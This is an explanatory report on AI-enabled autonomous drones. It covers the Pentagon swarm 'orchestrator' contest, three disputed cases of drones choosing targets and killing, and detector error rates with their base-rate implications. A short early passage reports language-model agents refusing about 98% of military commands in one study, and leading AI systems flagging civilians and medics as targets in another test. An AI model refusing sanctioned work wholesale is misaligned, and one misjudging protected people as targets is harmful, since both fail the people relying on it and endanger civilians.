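In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns plain-English orders into detailed commands for groups of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Someone with no special training should be able to speak or type an order such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*. Orders can also be conditional, for example to wait and save battery unless a threat crosses a certain line.

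Breaking Defense expects voice control to be the hardest part, since soldiers give orders under stress and amid loud noise. The software also has to plan for different kinds of vehicle and revise the plan without human help, because jamming may cut it off from its operators. The contest rules require it to give operators a realistic picture of communications and of what the machines are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". This requirement addresses a danger peculiar to this kind of interface, that a person who has given a clear order in English may assume the drones are carrying it out when they have lost contact or misunderstood.

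According to The Decoder, the contest had five phases over six months, ending with real-world tests, and Elon Musk's companies were among the entrants. OpenAI joined with two defence firms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the arrangement, that OpenAI's technology would translate commanders' speech into digital instructions but would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targeting. Even without that authority, if the model mistranslates which side of a river the drones should search, it changes what they may find and attack.

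An AI agent can misinterpret an instruction, unlike older automation such as a drone that flies between fixed points, according to a paper quoted by Defense One (2026). Agents may also refuse instructions. In a separate paper, agents based on the best-known language models rejected about 98% of military commands, although Saltsman, a co-author, has a commercial interest in an alternative. Refusal isn't dependable, however. Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports a test in which leading AI systems flagged civilians and medics as targets.

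Two demonstrations have gone beyond moving vehicles around. In one, a Pentagon experiment on 8 January 2026, a leader drone and three expendable ones struck three simulated tanks almost at the same moment. The narrator of the official video said the leader would identify what to hit. But Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the group, told Breaking Defense that one human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI. If Auterion is right, a person selected the targets, so the drones were not an autonomous weapon in the UN's sense.

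The other demonstration, by the American start-up Scout AI, used agents built on foundation models. According to TechSpot, an off-road vehicle drove to a set point and launched drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck without human intervention in real time. Here too, classification depends on whether the original order named that truck or only a kind of vehicle. Hitting a truck set out as a target is also much easier than finding the right one in traffic. In April 2026, OODA Loop reported that Scout had raised another $100 million and intended its model for logistics first and "soon for autonomous weapons".

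### What fielded drones carry

There seems to be no confirmed public case of a fielded lethal drone with a foundation model on board. Drones in Ukraine appear to use small, specialised models. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine there. Gupta and Reddie write that Ukrainian forces use models with millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and that these models are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. That comparison is loose, because some language models now have well under a billion parameters. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 probably also carried a detector, since Ukrainian experts said its code showed which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) relays their account from the New York Times.

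The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence that none exists. Governments rarely publish what software their weapons run, and investigators could read the code from Zaporizhzhia only because its makers hadn't encrypted the computer. A model's small size doesn't rule out that it works from descriptions, since one of the open-vocabulary detectors in Tsourveloudis's test has just 26 million parameters. Developers may also have used foundation models to write the code or label the training pictures for weapons that don't carry such models, and examining the wreckage probably wouldn't reveal this.

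## Has a drone already chosen its own target and killed?

It has probably happened, although no published case proves it. Three reports describe camera-guided drones that may have picked their own targets and killed people: in Libya in 2020, near the Ukrainian town of Chasiv Yar in 2024, and in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. (Weapons that home in on radar signals, such as the Harpy, have been able to select targets for much longer.)

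A convincing case must show that the drone could select its own target, that it did so on that flight, and that the attack killed somebody. People can easily mistake evidence for one of these points for evidence of all three. For example, a brochure may show that a drone has an autonomous mode, but not that a crew ever switched it on.

### Libya, 2020

The Libyan case rests on two paragraphs of a long UN report, mostly about breaches of an arms embargo. In late March 2020, Libya's Government of National Accord, with Turkish support, launched an offensive against the forces of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2, which Russell cites as a military weapon that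 leaked, is a Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. According to the panel, it was programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator, which amounted to "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The panel doesn't describe any particular attack by a Kargu-2 acting alone, with a date, a place or a victim. Because of the "or", piloted aircraft could have carried out every attack that killed someone. "Remotely engaged" is also an odd way to describe an attack without an operator. A drone with terminal guidance can also finish its attack without a data connection once a pilot has chosen the target. The word "find" suggests that the Kargu-2 did its own searching, but the drone has both manual and autonomous modes, as KPBS (2021) noted in its coverage of the report, and the passage doesn't explain how the panel knew which one the crews had used.

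The "significant casualties" mentioned in the next paragraph of the UN text were air-defence systems, although people may well have died in them. The phrase follows a mention of the Pantsir, a Russian-made air-defence system, and the same sentence goes on to discuss how crews used it to avoid jamming. Some readers took the phrase to mean deaths, and an article from The Verge, which the ICRC reproduces in its online casebook, takes it to mean casualties among Haftar's forces. But the article also acknowledges that the panel never says outright that the drones killed anyone, and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) makes the same point.

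The panel's job was to track arms shipments, and its evidence that the drones were in Libya is much stronger. It lists the Kargu-2 among Turkey's breaches of the embargo, with an identification date of 27 May 2020. The drones very probably reached Libya and may have attacked on their own, but the evidence that one of them killed a person without a human choosing the target is weak.

### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

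Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, says that his drones have chosen their own targets and killed. In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* reported a test that he had described at a press event. He is a former professional gamer who made his money in computer games, according to Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*.

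By his account, Ukrainian forces launched ten quadcopters towards the front line between Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in 2024 and switched them into what he calls "Terminator mode". The drones searched a defined area and attacked what they found. Nobody could view their camera feeds or call them back. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones later inspected the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

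If the account is accurate, this is the clearest of the three cases. People chose the area and the time and left everything else to the drones. The drones had almost no target profile, since they were apparently instructed to attack anything they could find.

The deaths, however, were inferred from the inspection flight. Chasiv Yar was one of the most heavily contested places on the front, and soldiers there also died from shells, mines and piloted drones. Later pictures of bodies and a wrecked truck can't show what hit them, or when, unless somebody filmed the same ground shortly before the test. The results also cover only some of the ten drones. The published accounts don't explain whether the others crashed, missed, hit the same targets again or struck something they shouldn't have.

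Kokhanovskyy, the only named source for the test, sells drones and so has an obvious reason to advertise what they can do. Tom's Hardware does not mention whether he witnessed the test. The Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed it and probably won't, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Ukraine prohibits fully autonomous targeting in the last stage of an attack, and Kokhanovskyy wants the government to change that rule. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he is also building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only for the final step.

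There are also reasons to believe him. The Ukrainian embassy hosted the press event, and the story was awkward for a government that officially keeps humans in charge of such attacks. Somebody inventing a success would probably have claimed more than two soldiers and a truck. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* also quotes him as saying that his company never repeated the trial. One academic interviewed by New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown that drones are more effective with humans in the loop, but the company might equally have stopped because of the rules or because terminal guidance was good enough.

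The claim is plausible, but nobody has corroborated it. Tom's Hardware calls the interview the most compelling evidence yet that an AI has killed people at its sole discretion. That may have been true in June 2026, but mainly because the Libyan evidence was so thin.

### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The evidence about Russian drones is different because it comes from wreckage. In April 2026, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian specialists had examined captured examples and found a capable onboard computer but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drone. The V2Us also appeared to pick targets independently and to fly in groups, recognising one another by painted markings. CSIS adds that Russia kept using them despite civilian casualties,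 but this is a general assessment, not an account of a particular strike.

On 1 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who advises the defence ministry, reported the same arrangement in a much more common drone, the Molniya. One that attacked a Ukrainian site carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. He called this "a bad sign," according to InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026). Civilian engineers and volunteers first developed the Molniya, a cheap winged drone, at what CSIS calls the "garage" level. The Russian state paid for mass production only after the drone had proved itself in battle.

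Five days later, a group of about six Molniyas flew towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. One exploded and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published the Ukrainian investigators' findings on 24 August, and Meduza gives a detailed summary. None of the drones had been transmitting radio signals, and they had no antennas for contact with an operator. They carried small commercial computers, made by the American company Nvidia, that sell for a few hundred dollars. The computer from the fatal strike was not encrypted, so the investigators could read its files. They found pictures of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course, and code that showed which types of object it had been trained to attack.

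This evidence is much stronger than in the other two cases. The missing antennas and the radio silence make a live pilot very unlikely. The code matters more than the computer because its list of target types shows what somebody wanted the image-recognition software to do. The same computer can steer a delivery robot, and Ukrainian intelligence has found one in a Russian cruise missile. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the chip "the best proof" that Russia is testing autonomous targeting, but a chip shows only that a drone could run such software.

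Outsiders have been able to check only part of this. Reporters from the New York Times saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers inside. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that it had made the computers. But Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the newspaper's article. The link between the deaths and the files therefore depends on the word of Ukrainian officials, whose government is a party to the war. Beskrestnov had publicly described the same design before the deaths, which gives their account some support.

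The number of articles about the strike adds little evidence, because Meduza, The Insider, Staples and Ruberry (2026) all rely on the same investigation. Ruberry's headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, presents the drone's autonomy as settled, but the article reports it as something experts believe. The headline of Tu.no's Norwegian agency report, *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), is more careful and attributes the finding to Ukraine.

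#### What did the machine choose?

Russian operators sent the drone to that gas station. According to the investigators, the software was then supposed to select its final target there, probably the propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. Whether this makes the drone an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the station, people selected it and the software only chose which part to hit. But if it was a tank, the operators specified a type of object and the software had to pick one, which is autonomous selection under the understanding that the chair of the Geneva talks put on record in September.

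The list of object types is a reason to call the weapon autonomous, because the same software could presumably have attacked similar tanks at a different site if the drone had strayed there. The UN wording also supports the label, since it depends on what a weapon can do rather than how narrowly its crew used it on one day. Still, the drone had far less freedom than the quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, because people had chosen one small site in advance.

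The drone never reached the tanks. It failed to get around a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded close to people sheltering there. The software therefore did not choose the three people who died as targets. It may not have chosen a tank yet either, and a piloted drone that hit the same wall could also have killed them. The most accurate description may be that a drone built to choose its own final target killed three people in a crash before it reached any target.

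Bondar calls the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with autonomous targeting caused civilian deaths. This is compatible with CSIS's earlier reference to civilian casualties from the V2U, since casualties include the wounded and CSIS's "likely" is a lower standard than "documented". Her claim also doesn't rule out earlier deaths among soldiers, or from another country's drones.

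#### Russian reactions and later claims

No Russian official seems to have answered the investigators' findings in public, but Russian media treated Beskrestnov's warnings as good news. Life.ru's *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026), published five days before the deaths, presents the Molniya without an antenna as an achievement of the defence industry and describes Beskrestnov as complaining about it. On 4 September, Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026) relayed, without disputing it, another of his statements, that Russian forces were actively using "smart" Molniyas loaded with the parameters of certain buildings and vehicles. Both outlets were repeating a Ukrainian official, so neither independently confirms what he said.

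Beskrestnov's September statement also leaves unclear whether crews load pictures of one particular building or of a type of building. The drone would be choosing its target only in the second case.

It is unclear how far Russia has gone beyond testing. Ukrainian officials told the New York Times that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. But on 3 July, three days before the deaths, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) reported Beskrestnov's claim that Russia was already using them there in large numbers. Both could be true, because an army at war can test a weapon by using it in large numbers against a city.

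### How much of the drone war is autonomous?

Mykhailo Fedorov, who has since left the post of defence minister, told the New York Times in an interview on 31 July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were also testing AI systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza notes that nobody has reported any deaths from these attacks. Fedorov's statement is good evidence that the tests exist, since an official in that position would know and had little reason to invent something that fits so poorly with his government's stated policy. It reveals very little about how well the systems work or how wide a choice of targets they have.

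Such trials make up a tiny part of the war. Most of the AI on armed drones provides terminal guidance, and even that was rare until recently. Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine contracted for in 2024, only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). Bondar found that drones with such guidance often needed only one or two attempts per target, compared with eight or nine for drones without it.

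Terminal guidance has since become much more common. According to Trench Art, Ukraine began fitting it to short-range attack quadcopters on a large scale in 2025 and to longer-range winged drones in 2026. The current share is uncertain because a 2026 count comparable to the 2024 one is hard to find.

These drones still need a pilot to choose what to attack. The Kyiv Independent compares the software to the focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" calls the current stage "task-level autonomy", meaning that software takes over particular jobs, such as tracking or navigation, but not the whole attack.

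Several studies have concluded that fully autonomous drones were not in use at all. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* judged that drones with machine vision could not distinguish targets independently and still relied on people to do it. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites CSIS for the view that systems able to find, select and engage targets by themselves don't exist on the Ukrainian battlefield. This can be reconciled with CSIS's own finding about the V2U because the two mostly concern different armies. The V2U is Russian, while CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* is about Ukrainian systems, which it found typically don't do all three.

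The institute's judgement is also more than a year old. The files from Zaporizhzhia suggest that by mid-2026 at least one type of Russian drone was trying to distinguish targets without human help, though they don't show that it did this well.

Drones now cause about 95% of Russian losses along the front, according to a figure from Fedorov reported in NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. By comparison, the Chasiv Yar and Zaporizhzhia cases together account for about five deaths, if every claim about them is correct. The true number of deaths caused by autonomous drones could be considerably higher, because such deaths are hard to detect, but pilots clearly still choose the targets in the great majority of strikes.

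### Why autonomy is so hard to prove

A piloted drone's video link produces a recording, the other side can pick up its radio signals, and the pilot knows what the target was. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a link may leave no operator logs or video feeds, which makes it harder to check whether an attack was lawful and easier to deny that it happened. Even the people who launched it may not know what it hit, which is why Kokhanovskyy's account depends on a second flight.

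Investigators are then left with the wreckage, but a drone that works properly destroys most of itself when it explodes. Some of the Molniyas that attacked Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and stayed largely intact. Evidence about autonomous drones therefore comes disproportionately from those that malfunctioned.

A missing antenna has more than one possible explanation. A drone can fly to a fixed point without a pilot by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, but it doesn't select a target. Some piloted drones in this war emit no radio signals because they trail a fibre-optic cable back to the operator, although investigators would normally find the cable and its spool in the wreckage. They need the drone's software to distinguish either type from an autonomous weapon.

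A drone's software can show what the drone was able to do, which may be enough to classify the weapon. But working out who is responsible for a particular death requires knowing what the drone did on that flight, and one drone may have several modes. The Kargu-2, for example, has a manual mode and an autonomous one, and both could leave identical debris. A stored image from the last seconds of the flight, with the software's chosen target marked on it, would come close to establishing what the drone did. The accounts of the Zaporizhzhia investigation in Meduza and The Insider mention terrain pictures and code, but no such image.

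Nearly everybody who could supply evidence also has a stake in the answer. Manufacturers gain from making their products sound more autonomous than they are. For example, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that footage of Russia's Lancet-3 drone showed hits on some artillery and rocket launchers, but that in February 2024 Western experts questioned how automated it was and whether it could recognise objects reliably. An army accused of an unlawful strike may insist that a person was in control or blame the software, whichever is less damaging. The government whose citizens died usually holds the wreckage and has its own reasons to publicise some findings and keep others secret. In the Zaporizhzhia case, the most useful next step would be for Ukraine to let independent specialists examine a complete copy of the computer's memory.

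## How reliably can a machine tell whom it may attack?

There seems to be no public error rate for any weapon that picks its own targets from camera images. A complete copy of the Zaporizhzhia drone's memory might show what it targeted on one flight, but not how often its software picks the right target. The closest evidence comes from civilian drones that search for missing people and from a few tests by defence researchers. The software in these tests often recognises people and vehicles well in clear images, but much less well at night, in dust or in unfamiliar places.

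Recognising things is also only part of the job. On a road used by both tanks and farm traffic, an attack can call for three kinds of judgement, in rising order of difficulty:

- *Object*: is that shape a tank or a tractor?
- *Status*: is that person a fighter or a civilian, and is a fighter wounded or trying to surrender?
- *Proportionality*: would the expected harm to the family in the farmhouse be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying the tank beside it?

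Researchers have often tested how well machines recognize objects, but they have hardly tested how well machines determine status, and they have studied proportionality judgments mainly in humans. They usually report a detector's recall, the share of the objects present that it finds, and its precision, the share of its detections that are correct. Improving one usually worsens the other. In the aerial test by Tsourveloudis, for example, one configuration reached 93% precision but found only 2% of the objects.

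### Recognising an object

In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested a general-purpose vision-language model on 289 pictures of vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model had to name each vehicle's type, such as armoured personnel carrier or military truck. It was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third. They link the variation to video quality.

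The pictures were already cropped to show each vehicle, so the model didn't have to find it. But nobody had trained the model for this task, and a specialised detector might do much better. The spread between the three videos is more informative than the scores themselves, because an average would have hidden that the model was wrong more often than right on one of them.

More training images help only if they cover the conditions the weapon will meet. The maker of a South Korean anti-tank missile advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make less than ten hours of film, and question whether that is enough for a weapon. The comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen still images can show far more variety than continuous film, but one can't tell from the advertised number how varied the images are.

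Height alone makes detection much less reliable. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that one standard detector did 30% worse on a collection of aerial images than on ground-level ones, and another did 50% worse.

### Bad light, bad weather and unfamiliar places

The most systematic test of changed conditions comes from search and rescue. For *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) took two collections of drone pictures, one of wilderness from high up and one of actors playing injured or lost people, seen from lower down. They added simulated smoke, dust, rain, darkness and other effects at three strengths, then ran three detectors of different designs. Each detector kept the threshold that had worked best on clear pictures, because a search team can't readjust it for unforeseen conditions. The table shows the share of people found at each effect's greatest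 strength.

| Condition | Wilderness pictures | Staged rescue scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75–79% | 88–89% |
| Smoke | 15–41% | 30–39% |
| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Rain | under 6% | 78–86% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

All three detectors missed everyone in the low-light setting, even though it represents a dim dusk, with about a twentieth of the original light, rather than full darkness. Simulated rain had little effect in one collection and a disastrous effect in the other. Part of this difference is an artefact, because the streaks grew with the size of the picture and so were much longer relative to the people in the larger wilderness images.

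Simulated darkness might exaggerate the problem, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested one detector on 300 real drone pictures taken at dusk or at night. It found 2 of the 759 people in them. Those pictures showed lit city streets, which differ from the training scenes in more than brightness, so darkness doesn't explain the whole failure. Extra training on darkened pictures raised recall in the simulated dusk to between 6% and 19%, but the retrained detector found only 4 people in the real pictures.

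Thermal cameras help detect people in the dark, but they don't make detection reliable. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, trained a standard detector on thermal drone images and tested it on recordings not used in training. It found 55% of the people, with about one false alarm for every seven images.

A detector can give more false alarms in a new place. In one experiment with daylight pictures from mountain searches, a detector's threshold was set at one location to give one false alarm in every two pictures. At other locations, the unchanged detector gave 1.7 times as many false alarms per picture in one run and 3.4 times as many in another.

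Published scores often hide this effect. In the copy of the mountain collection that Venkat and Anjali used, 66 of the 103 test pictures were identical to training pictures, so a detector could score well on them without learning to handle new ones. They also describe a detector used earlier in a real search for a missing hiker. It had found 84% of people with 79% precision on a standard test, but on 18,759 frames from the search it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes and rocks as people.

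Machines can do much better when the task is narrow. Venkat and Anjali cite a research drone that flew slow, low, planned routes over forest and combined the thermal images it took. It found 38 of 42 hidden people, with one false alert. But the people stayed still and were warmer than their surroundings, and the eight flights for which the team reported coverage took in only about six hectares. Reliability therefore depends on the particular system and setting, as Wood and colleagues argue about military AI in general.

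None of these tests included an opponent, who could look for the situations in which a detector does worst and create them on purpose. The figures above therefore probably overstate how well the same software would perform in a war. The ICRC holds that before commanders can lawfully use a weapon, they must understand how it reacts to deception, but public measurements of this are hard to find.

Deception endangers civilians more when fighters travel in civilian vehicles than when they set up decoys, since an attack on a decoy in a field wastes only the weapon. If an army responds to fighters' use of civilian vehicles by adding utility trucks to its target profile, the ICRC warns, it will also hit trucks full of people trying to flee.

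### Telling a fighter from a civilian

No public study seems to have tested whether software can tell from the air who is a fighter and who is a civilian. This is difficult partly because a person's status often depends on something a camera can't record. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his legal protection from attack if he wants to sell them, but loses it during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy, even though the two thefts could look identical on camera.

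Surrender is more visible but still ambiguous. A soldier who lowers a rifle and raises his hands can briefly look like one who is about to shoulder it and fire. Even governments disagree about what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, France and Belgium are among those that read it as surrender, while the United States and Canada read it only as a wish to negotiate. A wounded soldier may lie still, crawl or wave incoherently, and his status can change within seconds. When it is unclear whether someone is a civilian, the law presumes that they are. Developers would have to turn that presumption into a rule for what the software does when its confidence score is neither high nor low.

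Developers can measure indirect signs of a person's legal status, such as whether the person is carrying a weapon. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a detector that found 90% of the weapons in a set of surveillance images, and 94% of its detections were correct. That is a good result for a security camera, but carrying a weapon does not establish that a person may be attacked. A shepherd or a night watchman may carry a gun, and a soldier who has been shot and can no longer fight may still be holding one.

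The higher a drone flies, the harder it is to see the details that can indicate whether a person may be attacked, such as a rifle, an armband or a bandage. *VReID-XFD* (Hambarde, Proença and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which ten teams tried to recognise the same individuals in different videos, some filmed by drones at heights of about 6 to 120 metres. When the teams matched drone video with ground video, their average score fell from 33% at low altitude to 18% at very high altitude. The organisers explain that clothing texture, faces and accessories become practically invisible. The contest tested whether teams could recognise individuals, not whether they could judge a person's status, but rifles, armbands and bandages are about the same size as the details that were lost.

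#### A few fighters in a large crowd

Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone has 10 fighters and 990 civilians in view. Its software flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians, which would be far better than anything in the tests above. On average it flags 9.5 fighters and 9.9 civilians, so about half of the people it flags are civilians.

The software hasn't malfunctioned. There are so many civilians that a small share of them equals a large share of the fighters. If p is the proportion of fighters in view, t the share of fighters flagged and f the share of civilians flagged, then the proportion of flagged people who are civilians is:

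f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + tp]

Among 500 fighters and 500 civilians, the same software would flag 475 fighters and 5 civilians, so only about 1% of those flagged would be civilians. A precision figure therefore applies only to the mix of people in the test. In the weapon detector's test, about four images in five contained a weapon. Almost no images from an ordinary street would contain one, so most of the detector's alarms there could be false.

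An army could require a closer match before the weapon attacks. If the drone then flagged only half of the fighters and 0.1% of the civilians, it would flag 5 fighters and about 1 civilian. One in six of the people flagged would be a civilian, which is much better than one in two, but a commander who expected that share of strikes on people to kill civilians would have trouble calling the weapon discriminate.

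The example also assumes that every civilian runs the same 1% risk, but real mistakes are not spread so evenly. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026) found that, in scenes with nobody in them, between 63% and 79% of the false "person" detections from three of the detectors were on people's belongings. A weapon's mistakes would probably cluster too, on the people who most resemble what its model classifies as a fighter, such as men carrying long tools. Their risk could be much higher than the 1% average.

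### Judging proportionality

Software can help estimate civilian harm, one part of a proportionality judgement, by counting people near a target or modelling a blast. But the ICRC also includes foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects on a city after a strike damages its infrastructure. It also notes that the advantage of destroying identical objects changes with the wider military situation. A tank guarding a bridge may matter a great deal on the morning of a river crossing and very little the next day, even though it would look the same in images from both days.

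There are no agreed right answers when weighing civilian harm against military advantage. *Unreliable protection* (2020) examined how experts make these proportionality decisions. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the participants included 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law and ethics of war, and 234 military officers. Neither group reached reasonable agreement among its own members.

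This finding weakens the claim that humans reliably protect civilians by applying the rule. It doesn't strengthen the case for machines, though, because developers need correct answers to train and test software. If experts can't supply them, software could still apply one judgement consistently across thousands of strikes, but it would be whatever judgement its developers had chosen. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* raises the related concern that computed estimates may displace the qualitative part of the decision even when a person makes it.

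Tests of language models come closest to measuring how well a machine can judge whom it may attack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) has models act as commanders in simulated conflicts and counts how often they attack civilian objects or objects with both civilian and military uses. A low count wouldn't show that a model can judge proportionality, because an attack on a military target can still cause excessive civilian harm.

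Missed detections are also more dangerous in estimating civilian harm than in selecting targets. A weapon that misses a fighter loses a target, but if it recognises a tank and misses the people sheltering beside it, its estimate of civilian harm will be zero. In field trials by Venkat and Anjali, a person who stood or lay still in earth-coloured clothes appeared among two detectors' best 16 guesses in at most 7.5% of the samples. Nothing warns of this error, because, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out, a frame with no detections looks the same whether the place is empty or the software can't detect the people there. A careful designer would therefore want a strict threshold for targets and a very loose one for bystanders, but the loose one would produce so many false alarms that the weapon might seldom attack.

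### People make mistakes too

Defenders of autonomy reply that machines should be held to the standard of human performance, not perfection. Evidence of human error supports them. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were harmed in recent wars. The forces involved were trying to obey the law and reviewed every strike; they included members of the coalition against Islamic State. In a few cases, commanders had decided that the military gain outweighed the harm to civilians. In the vast majority, people had missed signs that civilians were present or mistaken civilians for fighters.

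Those are recognition errors, so better software could plausibly prevent some of them. It could, for example, alert a pilot to a child at the edge of the screen without choosing any targets itself. The incidents also don't provide a human error rate to compare with a machine's, because calculating one would require the number of strikes that went right and the number of attacks that somebody called off in time.

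A fair comparison would give people and machines the same missions, with the same mix of fighters and civilians, in the same weather. It would count civilians harmed per attack rather than mistakes per picture. The people should have the best available help, since the realistic alternative to an autonomous drone is a pilot with detection software and terminal guidance. The testers should be independent of the manufacturer, set the thresholds beforehand, and run the tests in places the developers haven't seen, against opponents who try to deceive both the people and the machines. They would also need to establish who the victims were, because any method will look accurate if an army assumes that everyone it kills was a fighter.

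Even then, a lower error rate could mean more deaths. If a machine made half as many mistakes per attack but allowed ten times as many attacks, it would make five times as many mistakes. The pace of targeting has already risen. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that the United States credits AI systems with generating about 1,000 targets a day in the war with Iran, and argues that armies deploy such systems without transparent testing. (These systems advise people and are not autonomous weapons.)

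No public comparison meets these conditions. Cost can't be the whole reason, since Vinaykumar and Kamasani, who list a high school as their affiliation, ran 168 test conditions on one consumer graphics card. Testing a weapon against a live opponent is much more expensive, though, and armies have good reasons not to publish their weapons' weaknesses. Until somebody does such a test, the claim that machines would spare more civilians than people do and the claim that they would spare fewer are both hypotheses.

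### Attacking only military objects, away from civilians

Limiting what the weapon may attack, and where, would avoid most of these judgements. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and to situations where no civilians are present. It says armed forces already use most of their autonomous weapons in roughly this way.

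The limit on objects helps because a tank remains a military object for as long as the weapon is likely to be in the air. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts it with a civilian bus temporarily carrying troops. The bus may be a lawful target at launch but carry only civilians by the time the weapon strikes. The limit on places removes the base-rate problem because there are no civilians present for the software to misidentify. It would instead mistake rocks, wrecks and decoys for targets.

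The two limits together come close to solving the problem for a warship on the open sea or a radar in a closed military zone. They work less well elsewhere on land. Somebody has to establish that an area is empty and will stay empty, and the rescue tests suggest that a drone's camera is a poor way to do it. A tank crew can climb out to surrender when the weapon is already diving. The weapon can also stray or crash, as the drone in Zaporizhzhia did.

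The limits would also rule out many of the targets that armies want to attack with cheap drones. Drones in Ukraine attack infantry and ordinary trucks as well as tanks, often around towns where some residents have stayed. A gas station's propane tanks aren't military by nature, and the quadcopters near Chasiv Yar were apparently set to attack everything they detected. An army that accepted both limits might lose an advantage over an enemy that didn't.

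### Attackers who don't need accuracy

In the hypothetical crowd of 1,000, 9.9 of the 19.4 flags would be mistakes for a commander who obeys the law, but a terrorist willing to kill anyone would count all 19.4 as successes. He needs only a detector that finds people, and one that misses half of them would still leave him 500 targets. He can also choose a sunny afternoon and a crowded square, the conditions in which detectors work best.

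Poor reliability mainly slows armies that test their weapons, review their legality and answer to courts and voters. It does much less to restrain a government that accepts civilian deaths, as Russia appears to have done when it kept using the V2U drone. Even indiscriminate users care about some failures, such as drones that attack their own side. Better recognition software would reduce those failures too, so research that helps a lawful army's weapons distinguish targets more accurately could also make an assassin's weapons more dependable.

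## Who could acquire such weapons, and what stands in the way?

Some autonomous weapons are much harder to obtain than others. O'Neill (2024) divides them into three classes in *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. A "minimum viable product" is a home-made weapon built from civilian parts. A "military off-the-shelf" weapon comes ready-made from an arms manufacturer. A "boutique" weapon is an expensive system that a major power develops for one purpose, such as getting through an enemy's air defences.

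| Class | Likely users | Likelihood of spreading | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable product | Armed groups, criminals, weaker armies | Very high | Medium, but low in small numbers |
| Military off the shelf | Armies, larger armed groups | High | Higher, especially in large numbers |
| Boutique | A few of the richest states | Low | Very high |

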